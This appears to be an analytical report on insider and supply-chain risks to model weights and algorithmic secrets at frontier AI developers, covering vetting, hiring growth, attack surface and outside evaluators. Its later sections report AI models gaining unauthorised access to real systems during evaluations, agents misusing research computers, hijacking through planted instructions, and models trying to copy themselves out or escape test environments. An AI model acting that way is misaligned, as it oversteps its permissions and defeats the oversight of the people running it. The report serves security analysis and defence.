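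OpenAI has given less detail. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), the company says its main code repository does not contain model weights and much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, described increasingly strict security levels. At one of the middle levels, nobody outside the core research team could access raw weights alone without an exception. The framework was a plan for future models and did not include the number of people who could access the weights at the time.

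These are the companies' own descriptions, and none includes a headcount for any of the four kinds of access. The limits may also not have kept up with the models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on why the company delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, and that the delay was mainly to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

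### Can a large company keep a small pool?

The main reply to the counterargument is that a company can grow without enlarging its insider pool. This seems right for permission to read the weights. If a developer with 3,000 employees and one with 100 each authorise 60 equally trustworthy people to read them, both face the same risk from those readers.

The reply is less convincing for people who can change the systems. More products and machines need more engineers to maintain them, and some of those engineers write code that runs on the same machines as the weights. This group also includes security staff. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, and reported 5.2% in 2025. At that share, a company of 500 people would have 26 security staff and a company of 4,000 would have 208. Only some of them can alter the controls on the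 weights, but that number probably grows with the company unless management deliberately limits it.

A two-person rule also helps less with code changes than with requests to read the weights. A reviewer can more easily judge whether a colleague needs the weights than notice that an innocent-looking line in complicated software does something harmful. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, and uses its AI model, Claude, to help people review routine changes.

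The smaller company has another advantage, which is that its pool can never exceed its headcount. The larger company's pool stays small only while its controls work. Suppose that a mistake in the permissions lets all staff read the weights for 5% of the year, or about 18 days. The number of people with access, averaged over the year, becomes

0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 3,000 = 207

for the company with 3,000 employees, and 62 for the company with 100. The larger company now has more than three times the risk, although both have authorised the same 60 people. This overstates the difference somewhat, because a compromised employee would have to discover the mistake before someone fixed it. But such gaps do occur in practice. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks.

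A large developer can limit how many people can read its weights, but it has to pay for the controls and keep them working, while a very small developer's headcount already limits the number. A small developer that gives everyone access and has no monitoring could still be easier to steal from.

### Algorithmic insights are harder to confine

It is much harder to limit access to a small group for algorithmic insights than for weights. An engineer can't improve a training technique without learning how it works, so the number of people who know these insights tends to grow with the number who work on training. Limits on outbound data don't help either, because a connection that would take 18 days to leak two terabytes of weights can send a ten-kilobyte description of a technique in less than a hundredth of a second.

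OpenAI apparently kept its weights out of a shared code repository that held a good deal of its know-how. Five people familiar with its practices told AsiaOne that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details behind many of its projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Slack, a messaging service. The main repository was so dense that it may once have deterred thieves, but they can now use AI agents to search it. OpenAI says that it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

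People also discuss insights about how to train a model, and an audio recorder can capture those conversations even though it can't capture the weights. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room.

One good defence for a large developer is to split its insights between teams. Suppose that 1,200 researchers share 40 insights. If everyone knows all 40, a single compromised person can give them all away, but only one is exposed if each insight is known only to a separate team of 30. If 1 in 10,000 researchers is compromised each year, the chance of at least one compromise is about 11% a year either way, but separating the teams makes the expected loss about 40 times smaller.

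Real teams can't be that separate, because someone has to combine the insights to train a model, and researchers get ideas from one another's work. *Lock Down the Labs*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 *Situational Awareness*, argued that protection for algorithmic secrets was already overdue. But Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition was too intense for AI leaders to give up speed for security.

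Splitting up information can also weaken a company's internal checks. Anthropic used to require that all staff with regular clearance receive its unredacted reports on the risks of its models. Since July 2026 it has required only that at least 200 employees receive them, because some of the information may be too sensitive to share widely, "especially in light of the company's ongoing growth". The other staff still get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic set the minimum so that enough employees could object if the public version left out something important.

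## Can personnel vetting keep up with hiring at frontier developers?

Anthropic's growth, which made the company more careful with its risk reports, has been very fast. It had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 by that December, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. It had roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which drew on the company's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic has to decide which of its employees to trust when most of them are new.

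### How many employees are new

OpenAI has also grown quickly. Pasricha counted 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 that December. According to Tetley (2026), the Financial Times put the number at about 4,500 in March 2026 and reported that OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year.

| Developer | Date | Staff | Joined since the previous date, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | |
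| | December 2023 | 300 | 72% |
| | End of 2024 | 940 | 68% |
| | 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | 82% (21 months) |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | |
| | December 2023 | 770 | 51% |
| | March 2026 | 4,500 | 83% (27 months) |
| | End of 2026 (planned) | 8,000 | 44% (9 months) |

The share of Anthropic's staff with less than a year's service depends on its headcount in September 2025, which has to be estimated. If the company grew by a steady percentage from the end of 2024, its headcount multiplied by about 2.7 a year and was about 1,970 in September 2025. In that case, at least 63% of the 5,300 staff it had a year later had less than a year's service. If it instead added the same number of people every month, it had about 2,810 staff in September 2025, and the share was at least 47%.

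Both figures are minimums because they assume that nobody left. If headcount multiplies by g in a year and a share a of the original staff leaves, the share with under a year's service is

1 − (1 − a)/g

If g is 2.7 and a is 10%, this comes to about 67%. For a company that has stopped growing and loses the same 10% of its staff, it is 10%.

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI group are harder to compare because each is part of a larger company. xAI, for example, is in the same SpaceX unit as the social network X, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Counting only the researchers in such a group leaves out people elsewhere in the parent company who run its data centres and networks, while counting everyone at the parent includes many people who have nothing to do with AI.

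### What each check can find

Vetting is a series of checks, some before a person starts work and some long afterwards.

| Step | What it can find | What it misses | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | False names, forged documents | The intentions of someone using their real name | Minutes to days |
| Commercial background check | Criminal records, invented jobs | Foreign intelligence contacts, openness to blackmail | Days to weeks |
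| Government clearance | Money trouble, foreign ties, lies about either | Disloyalty that has left no trace | Months |
| Continuous evaluation | New arrests, debts or suspicious travel | A change of heart that leaves no record | Ongoing |
| Exit procedures | Unusual downloads, missing devices | Whatever the person remembers | Days |

Most technology companies rely on commercial background checks. *AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide agenda (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), concluded that these are insufficient against recruitment by foreign states. They typically cover only criminal records and past employment, so they can't show whether a foreign intelligence service already knows the candidate or could put pressure on them.

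The agenda is based on a workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts. The participants ranked stronger, government-style checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not put them among the ten most important priorities. The conclusion about commercial checks is expert judgement, since nobody has measured how many state recruits these checks miss. But it is hard to dispute, because a competent foreign intelligence service would choose someone without a criminal record.

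A US government clearance goes much further. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, describe up to six steps:

1. The candidate receives a conditional job offer, and a government agency sponsors them for a clearance.
2. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire and may give fingerprints.
3. The agency checks credit, identity, citizenship and law enforcement records, and may then grant an interim clearance.
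4. An investigator verifies the answers and may interview the candidate, their references and other contacts.
5. A trained official weighs the file against government-wide guidelines.
6. Automated systems keep checking the person for as long as they hold the clearance.

The investigation can cover finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. Some agencies add a polygraph test. Applicants who lie on the questionnaire can face legal consequences beyond losing the job.

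An AI developer can't buy clearance investigations for its staff. Walsh and colleagues explain that a candidate needs an agency's sponsorship and a job that requires classified information. A commercial model's weights are normally company property and not classified, so guarding them doesn't by itself qualify an engineer. Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles or using parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The government took a small step in this direction in June 2026, when a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with AI companies and listed help with personnel vetting as one possible form of assistance.

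The most detailed private substitute for government vetting is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force that Thiergart co-leads. It divides jobs into five tiers, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and the company checks it against sources that private firms can lawfully use. The top two tiers add interviews with the employee and with references. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited.

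Checks at hiring can't catch people who become disloyal later, as most known American spies seem to have done. The US government used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five to ten years. It now runs continuous checks on seven kinds of data, including foreign travel, credit, criminal activity and suspicious financial activity. A private employer can buy credit and court records, but it generally can't see a bank's confidential reports to the government or a traveller's border records. To compensate, the SL5 draft calls for screening people again every 13 to 18 months, with the shorter interval for the top tier.

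When someone leaves, a developer can cut off their accounts, collect their devices and look through their recent downloads. This works for weights and files but not for the algorithmic insights the person remembers. The SL5 draft adds restrictions on later employment for custodians of the weights. California law makes that difficult because it voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so a former employee there can usually join a rival the next day, provided they don't use the old employer's trade secrets.

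### Vetting queues

The number of people waiting for a vetting decision equals the number hired per day multiplied by the days each decision takes. OpenAI's plan for 2026 meant hiring about 12 people a day, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. At that rate, about 170 people would be waiting if every hire needed a two-week check. If every hire needed a six-month investigation, about 2,160 would be waiting, or 27% of a company of 8,000. A company of the same size that only replaced the 10% of its staff who left each year would have about 400 people waiting for six-month investigations.

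A developer can make new staff wait until their background investigation ends, which puts it at a disadvantage when rivals are hiring too, or it can let them start sooner. Government agencies let people start early with interim clearances, and the SL5 draft allows provisional access if the company adds other safeguards. The faster a company grows, the larger the share of its staff who have only provisional access.

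If vetting is tiered so that only one hire in ten needs the six-month investigation, the queue falls to about 216 people. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends a similar approach, with light screening for most employees, a review of foreign contacts for those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, and the strictest checks for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards.

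The burden of repeat screening depends on a company's size. A company of 8,000 that rescreens everyone every 18 months has to complete about 15 reviews a day even if it hires nobody, which is more than OpenAI's 12 new hires a day. But these reviews are predictable, and managers already know the people under review. A security office can plan its staffing for them years ahead, whereas a company that nearly triples in a year must also nearly triple its team of investigators, and the new investigators need vetting too.

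### What the law forbids

US employment law forbids private employers from using several of the government's vetting methods. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act stops most private employers from giving applicants lie detector tests. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars questions about disability, including mental illness, before a job offer and limits them afterwards.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from rejecting people because of their national origin. It makes an exception for jobs with security requirements under a federal statute or executive order, but most jobs at an AI developer don't have such requirements. Immigration law also bars employers from preferring citizens over some other groups of workers, such as refugees, unless a law or government contract requires it.

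State law also complicates vetting. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, requires an employer that commissions an outside investigation of a candidate's character to disclose the investigation's nature and scope, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. An article in Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

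Export law, by contrast, treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States as an export to the employee's home country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and also cut off its foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

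A rule that permanently excluded foreigners from sensitive work would make that work harder to staff. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that commercial AI's internationally mobile workforce is incompatible with classified work, and that changing this would take a developer years of restructuring.

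Just Security is more optimistic, because defence and chip companies have managed foreign employees' access for decades. Under one set of arms-export rules, for example, employers check for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, or business ties there, but nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because although clearing a whole research staff looks impractical, a developer that needs only a few dozen custodians for its weights can probably find enough people who would pass, and a larger developer has more candidates to choose from.

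### Thefts and false identities

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company took place at Google, one of the industry's largest firms. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for the benefit of China, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. Prosecutors said he wanted the material for a start-up there.

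This case is weak evidence for deeper checks at hiring, although Gekker and colleagues cite it as a sign that conventional checks may be insufficient. Google hired Ding in 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), and he began copying files in 2022, so an investigation in 2019 might have found nothing. Monitoring and repeat screening had a better chance of catching him, as did a rule like the one in the SL5 draft's third tier, which restricts second jobs and requires staff to report foreign contacts. Fast growth therefore explains little about this case. Size may have mattered, since a side business is easier to hide among tens of thousands of colleagues, but Google also had far more money for monitoring than any start-up.

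Judge Vince Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. By comparison, Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files on missile detection and related military technology, got 46 months and a $100,000 fine after pleading guilty, according to the Justice Department. Two cases are limited evidence, but a year in prison is a weak deterrent when the secrets are this valuable.

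Fast hiring matters more in the North Korean cases. Gekker and colleagues describe operatives who got remote IT jobs at US companies with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the employer's computers running so that the worker appears to be in the country. A criminal record check doesn't help when it returns the record of the person whose identity was stolen. Meeting each new employee in person and handing over the laptop there would defeat much of the scheme at little cost. A company of any size can do this, but one that hires a dozen people a day, many of them remote, is more tempted to skip it and gives impostors more openings to apply for.

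Disputes over people who change jobs show a different weakness in vetting. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, a competitor, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain secrets, which OpenAI denied. If the allegations are true, the industry's rapid growth is a more plausible factor than xAI's size, since xAI was only about two years old and developers that expand this quickly hire many of their experienced people from one another. A background check would not flag such a person, because their employment history is exactly what the new employer wants.

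None of these cases involved frontier model weights. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The cases show that insiders at technology companies steal designs and documents, and that people with false identities can get past employers, but they don't show how often weights are stolen. Better vetting would not prevent every theft. Delaney and colleagues warn that foreign agents are difficult to catch even with world-class personnel security.

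### Growth rate and size

The cases suggest two ways for a company to acquire a disloyal employee. It can hire someone who is already compromised, or an existing employee can turn. The first risk depends on the number of people hired in a year, h, and the second on the number employed, N. If q is the chance that a new hire is compromised and passes the checks, and p is the yearly chance that an existing employee turns, the expected number of compromised insiders gained in a year is

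qh + pN

The table uses invented rates of 1 in 5,000 for q and 1 in 10,000 for p. Every company in it loses 10% of its original staff during the year.

| Company | Staff at year end | Hires in the year | Expected compromises | Per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, stable | 5,000 | 500 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Large, doubling | 5,000 | 2,750 | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| Small, stable | 200 | 20 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
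| Small, doubling | 200 | 110 | 0.042 | 0.21 |

Total risk depends mostly on size. Even the large, stable company has 14 times as many expected compromises as the small one that is doubling. But risk per employee depends only on growth, and is 1.75 times as high at the fast-growing companies as at the stable ones.

Risk per employee matters more if each company limits its insider pool to the same number of people. Suppose each gives 60 employees access to its weights, drawn evenly from across its new and old staff. The yearly chance of a compromise is about 0.7% at the large, stable company and 1.3% at the small company that is doubling in size. The large company can also afford better vetting. If that halved the risk from both its new and old staff, its yearly chance of a compromise would fall to about 0.4%, less than a third of the small company's.

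Anthropic probably grew faster, relative to its size, when it was smaller. In December 2023, when it had 300 employees, at least 72% of them had joined that year. In September 2026, when it had almost 18 times as many, the minimum share who had joined in the previous year was probably between 47% and 63%. Anthropic could then choose 60 custodians from some 2,000 to 2,800 people with at least a year's service, minus any who had left. In 2023 it had at most 85 such people, and would have had to trust most of them to fill the same list.

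## What do internal software, AI agents and suppliers add to the attack surface?

Even if a company chooses 60 trustworthy custodians, an outsider can still attack the software they use, and a company runs much more software than its most secret work needs. A ten-person AI start-up has email, a chat system, a code repository and a cloud account. As it grows, it adds a payroll service, a customer database, a publishing tool for its website, several systems for testing and releasing code, and dashboards that stay online after the projects that needed them end. Each of these systems has its own accounts and settings, and outside companies maintain many of the systems.

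### From a minor system to a valuable one

An intruder can usually break in somewhere other than the machines that hold the weights and then move from system to system, which security specialists call lateral movement. For example, they might steal one employee's chat password and search old messages for an access key, a string of characters that lets a program log in by itself. The key might open a code repository, and the code might show how to reach the build system, which turns source code into the programs the company runs. An intruder who can alter the build system's output can get their own code onto the machines that hold the weights.

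Suppose a company has m minor systems, an intruder breaks into each with probability a in a year, and each break-in leads on to the weights with probability b. The expected number of thefts by this route is

m × a × b

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each minor system has a 2.5% chance of being broken into each year (a). A company with 400 minor systems can then expect ten break-ins a year, and one with 20 can expect one every two years. If the larger company has separated its systems so well that the chance of a break-in leading to a theft (b) is 1 in 1,000, while the smaller one runs everything on a single network and b is 1 in 20, the larger company can expect 0.01 thefts a year and the smaller one 0.025. This result depends heavily on b. If the larger company's systems were as poorly separated as the smaller one's, it could expect a theft every two years.

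Growth almost always increases m. It may also increase b, because people build new tools to connect existing systems, and every connection is a possible route for an attacker.

### What grows with staff, products and models

The parts of the attack surface grow for different reasons. This is a rough classification:

| Part of the attack surface | Grows mostly with |
|---|---|
| Accounts, laptops, chat messages, shared documents | Staff |
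| Forgotten permissions and old project folders | Staff and the company's age |
| Release systems, published code, previews for partners | Products |
| Data suppliers and outside evaluators | The number and capability of models |
| Internal code and tools | Staff, and now AI agents |
| Outside software packages | The number of programs, though even a small firm uses many |
| Email, payroll, code hosting and website publishing services | Hardly anything, since a firm of any size needs about one of each |

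Outside packages are dangerous for small firms too. In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free package that connects applications to AI services and is downloaded millions of times a day. The code collected login credentials until it was discovered, and the maintainers removed it within hours. Nolan (2026) reported that thousands of companies were affected, including Mercor, a $10 billion startup that recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

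A larger company is more likely to install a poisoned package while it is available. If the bad version stays up for three hours and a company makes k fresh installations a day at random times, the chance that it installs the bad version at least once is 1 − e^(−k/8). That is 22% for a company that makes two installations a day and practically 100% for one that makes 200. But either company could avoid most such attacks by waiting a week before accepting new versions, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. This takes little effort, and not much more at the larger company.

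Internal code used to grow roughly in line with the number of programmers, but with AI it can grow much faster. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026). In a survey by Anthropic (2025), 132 of its engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of the work they did with its model Claude would not otherwise have been done, including extra internal tools such as dashboards. Even a harmless dashboard needs permission to read data, and its author may forget about it.

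Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company's staff were building training environments, the sets of tasks on which a model practises, faster than its review systems could vet them. The company also found problems that came from "messy code accumulating over time". In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Most of the faults concerned the quality of training, not the risk of theft, but a backlog like this could just as easily hide a security hole.

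### OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), carrying New York Times reporting. Executives told staff that April but kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security because they thought the hacker was acting alone and not for another country. The company did not inform the FBI.

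The hacker stole algorithmic insights, not weights. OpenAI's size does not explain the theft well, since the company had only about 375 employees in February 2023. Nobody has publicly explained how the hacker got in, but any firm whose staff discuss secrets on a chat system is exposed to the same kind of theft.

Anthropic had three lapses in less than a month in spring 2026. In the first, an outside tool that it used to publish material on its website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March, in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them, including a draft announcement of a powerful new model, Mythos. Anthropic blamed human error and said the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data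 or security architecture. Apple and Google have made similar mistakes, and a small start-up could too.

Five days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. It uploaded about 500,000 lines of original code to a public package site instead of only the finished program. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the leak did not expose model weights, and Anthropic said it included no sensitive customer data or credentials. But Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, warned that the code could reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work, the kind of information an intruder needs for lateral movement.

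Haste seems the best explanation for this leak, though the evidence is thin. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blaming a manual step in the release process. Paz suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. A similar leak occurred in February 2025, when Anthropic probably had between a quarter and a third as many staff, so it is hard to blame headcount. The number of releases matters more. If one release in 500 exposes something by accident, a company that makes 100 releases a year has an 18% chance of at least one exposure, however many people it employs.

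The third lapse came closest to a frontier model. Members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day in April that Anthropic announced its limited release to about 40 companies. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own. The group could use the model, which does not require having a copy of its weights.

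Besides the contractor's login, the group needed the model's location. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported that they guessed it using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor. So information from Mercor, a data supplier, helped outsiders misuse an evaluator's access to Anthropic's most sensitive model. Neither supplier held the weights, and none of the steps required an attack on Anthropic's own network.

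David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. This extends the counterargument about size to partners. At the illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 used earlier, 3,000 people would give a 26% yearly chance of at least one compromised insider. The real rate of misuse is probably higher, because sharing a login with friends is a much smaller step than espionage. Size therefore made a leak more likely, but it did not clearly cause this one, because the group got in through an evaluation contractor rather than any of the 40 companies. A much smaller developer might also have hired that contractor, and any firm could make the mistake of using a guessable location.

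The Mercor breach also shows how one supplier can expose several competitors. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. The stolen material may have revealed how leading developers train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A small developer that bought data from Mercor would have faced the same danger and had less power to demand better security.

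Anthropic's own assessment supports the counterargument more than these incidents do. In early April, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic gave three reasons: Mythos was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that its monitoring was not built for, and new infrastructure was appearing quickly. Only the third clearly comes with a company's growth. A small developer that trained an equally capable model would be just as attractive to those attackers, and its monitoring could also be inadequate for its staff's use of agents.

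Anthropic responded by reassigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Several of the changes should lower b in the formula above. For example, the company's computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. If the 150 engineers spent three months on this, the work took about 37 person-years. A company of 100 people couldn't spare that much, although it would also have fewer old systems to fix.

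### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators test, for example, whether a model could help with cyberattacks or whether its safeguards work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers that sign it to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Small frontier developers need evaluation too, because the need comes from what a model can do. If eight evaluators each assign 15 people, 120 outsiders get some form of access. That is equal to about 2% of the staff at a company of 5,000, but more than the entire staff at a company of 100.

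How dangerous those outsiders are depends on what they can reach. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three levels:

- black-box access, with which evaluators can send the model questions and see its answers;
- grey-box access, which adds partial information about its workings or the ability to train it further on their own data;
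- white-box access, which includes the weights, the model's design and its training data.

Giving outside evaluators more access to a model allows better tests but makes leaks more damaging. The framework therefore matches six types of access against seven categories of risk, from model theft to access that continues after the evaluation ends. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and recommends familiar principles, such as giving each evaluator the least access the test requires and setting an end date for that access. Google funded the work, and developers have an interest in limiting what outsiders see, but the proposal would also help evaluators by giving developers fewer reasons to refuse them.

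When outside evaluators test a model, the main risk of weight theft comes from white-box access. A developer can reduce this risk by having them work on the developer's machines, where its limits on outbound data still apply. Fewer people then hold copies of the weights, but the developer has to let outsiders into systems it would otherwise reserve for a few employees.

Evaluators' systems can also let a model out. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a third-party evaluator's environment was unintentionally left connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It said that its hardening work that spring had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

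Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a common set of rules. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the evaluator should check this before every test. The evaluator should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and use software that can stop a test as soon as the model exceeds the test's limits. A large developer can write such rules once and apply them to every evaluator. A small developer can copy Anthropic's published rules, but it still has to check that its evaluators comply.

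### AI agents as insiders

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often using an employee's accounts and permissions. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents, which employees direct, worked more than its employees did, by six hours to one. This figure excludes agents that run entirely on their own, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026).

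The six-to-one ratio compares hours worked, not numbers of agents and employees. If an employee works 40 hours a week, their agents work 240, which is less than one and a half agents running day and night. At that ratio, a company with Anthropic's 5,300 staff would have agents working as many hours as 31,800 full-time employees, and a team of 100 would have agents working as many hours as 600.

An AI agent can become an insider threat if an outsider hijacks it by planting instructions in a web page or document it reads, or if the model itself misuses its access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that an internal model might try to copy itself out of the company. The paper also raises concerns about models kept for research, some without safeguards and some trained to behave badly, because a company may never evaluate them for dangerous abilities. OpenAI has disclosed that agents misused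 its research computers in July 2026.

The earlier formulas for insiders assume that people turn independently of one another. Agents that run on the same model share its flaws. Let c be the chance that this year's model has a flaw that makes it misuse its access in some rare situation, and r the chance that a given agent meets that situation during the year. For n agents, the chance of at least one misuse is

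c × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

The table uses illustrative values of 1% for c and 1 in 1,000 for r, and one agent means 40 hours of work a week. The third column shows the risk if the agents were independent and each had the same average risk, 1 in 100,000.

| | Agents | Chance of misuse if independent | Chance of misuse with a shared flaw | Expected misuses if the flaw exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team of 100 | 600 | 0.6% | 0.45% | 0.6 |
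| Company of 5,300 | 31,800 | 27% | 1.0% | 32 |

If the agents share a flaw, the large company is only about twice as likely as the small team to have at least one misuse, although it has 53 times as many agents. But when misuse occurs at the large company, it occurs in about 32 places at once.

Shared flaws also weaken the two-person rule. If one agent needs another's approval and both run on the same model, whatever led the first to make a harmful request may lead the second to approve it. A different model would make a better reviewer, and a person might be better still, but people don't have the time. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. At Anthropic, the amount of code submitted per engineer grew fivefold in six months, according to 华尔街见闻. A team that previously had just enough time to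 review every change by hand could now review only one in five in the same time.

Agents can give a small team much of a large firm's insider problem even if it hires no one. A team of a hundred people could once keep track of what each colleague was doing, but it can't keep track of 600 agents working at all hours. The number of agents depends on the team's computing budget, not on how fast it can recruit. An agent can also start work seconds after an employee asks for it, without any equivalent of the vetting a human hire goes through.

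Agents are in some ways easier to secure than people. A company can record everything an agent does and withdraw its permissions immediately, but it can't monitor an employee's private life or erase what they remember. Anthropic automatically checks infrastructure code before it goes into use, and has built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape certain test and training environments before it takes effect. Developing these controls costs about as much for 600 agents as for 31,800, so the expense is a greater burden for the small team. The team could instead keep agents away from the weights and the training systems, but then it would have to do by hand some of the work that rivals most use agents for.

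## What do cloud resale, government and sovereign deployments add?

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, customers receive the model's answers and the developer keeps the weights. But a bank may want the model to run inside the cloud it already uses, and a weapons laboratory may want it on a network with no outside connection. To serve such customers, the developer often has to let another organisation store or run a copy of the weights, which adds a place where they could be exposed.

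### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers many developers' models to customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS documentation quoted in the forum thread *Amazon Bedrock*, AWS keeps a separate account for each developer in each region where Bedrock operates. After the developer delivers its model, AWS makes a full copy of the developer's software in that account. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and the developer has no access to them. Customers receive only the model's answers, but a copy of the weights is outside Anthropic's control.

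Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists 27 AWS regions from which customers can call Claude. AWS can pass a call from one region to another, so a listed region may not hold a copy of the model. Seven of the 27 can process a call without sending it to another region, so they must hold a copy. Three of these are in the United States, and the others are in Japan, Australia, Sweden and Ireland. Bedrock also offers Anthropic's Mythos models, which only verified customers may use, and OpenAI's GPT models, the latter according to AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*.

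A developer can sell through a cloud company without giving it this role. Under Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS handles login and billing while Anthropic runs the models on infrastructure it manages. With Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, customers can choose between a version that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages. In the Google-managed version, Google can redirect a request from the central United States to western Europe when it runs short of chips (Larbi and Nardini, 2026, *Claude at scale on Google Cloud*), so both places need a copy of the model ready.

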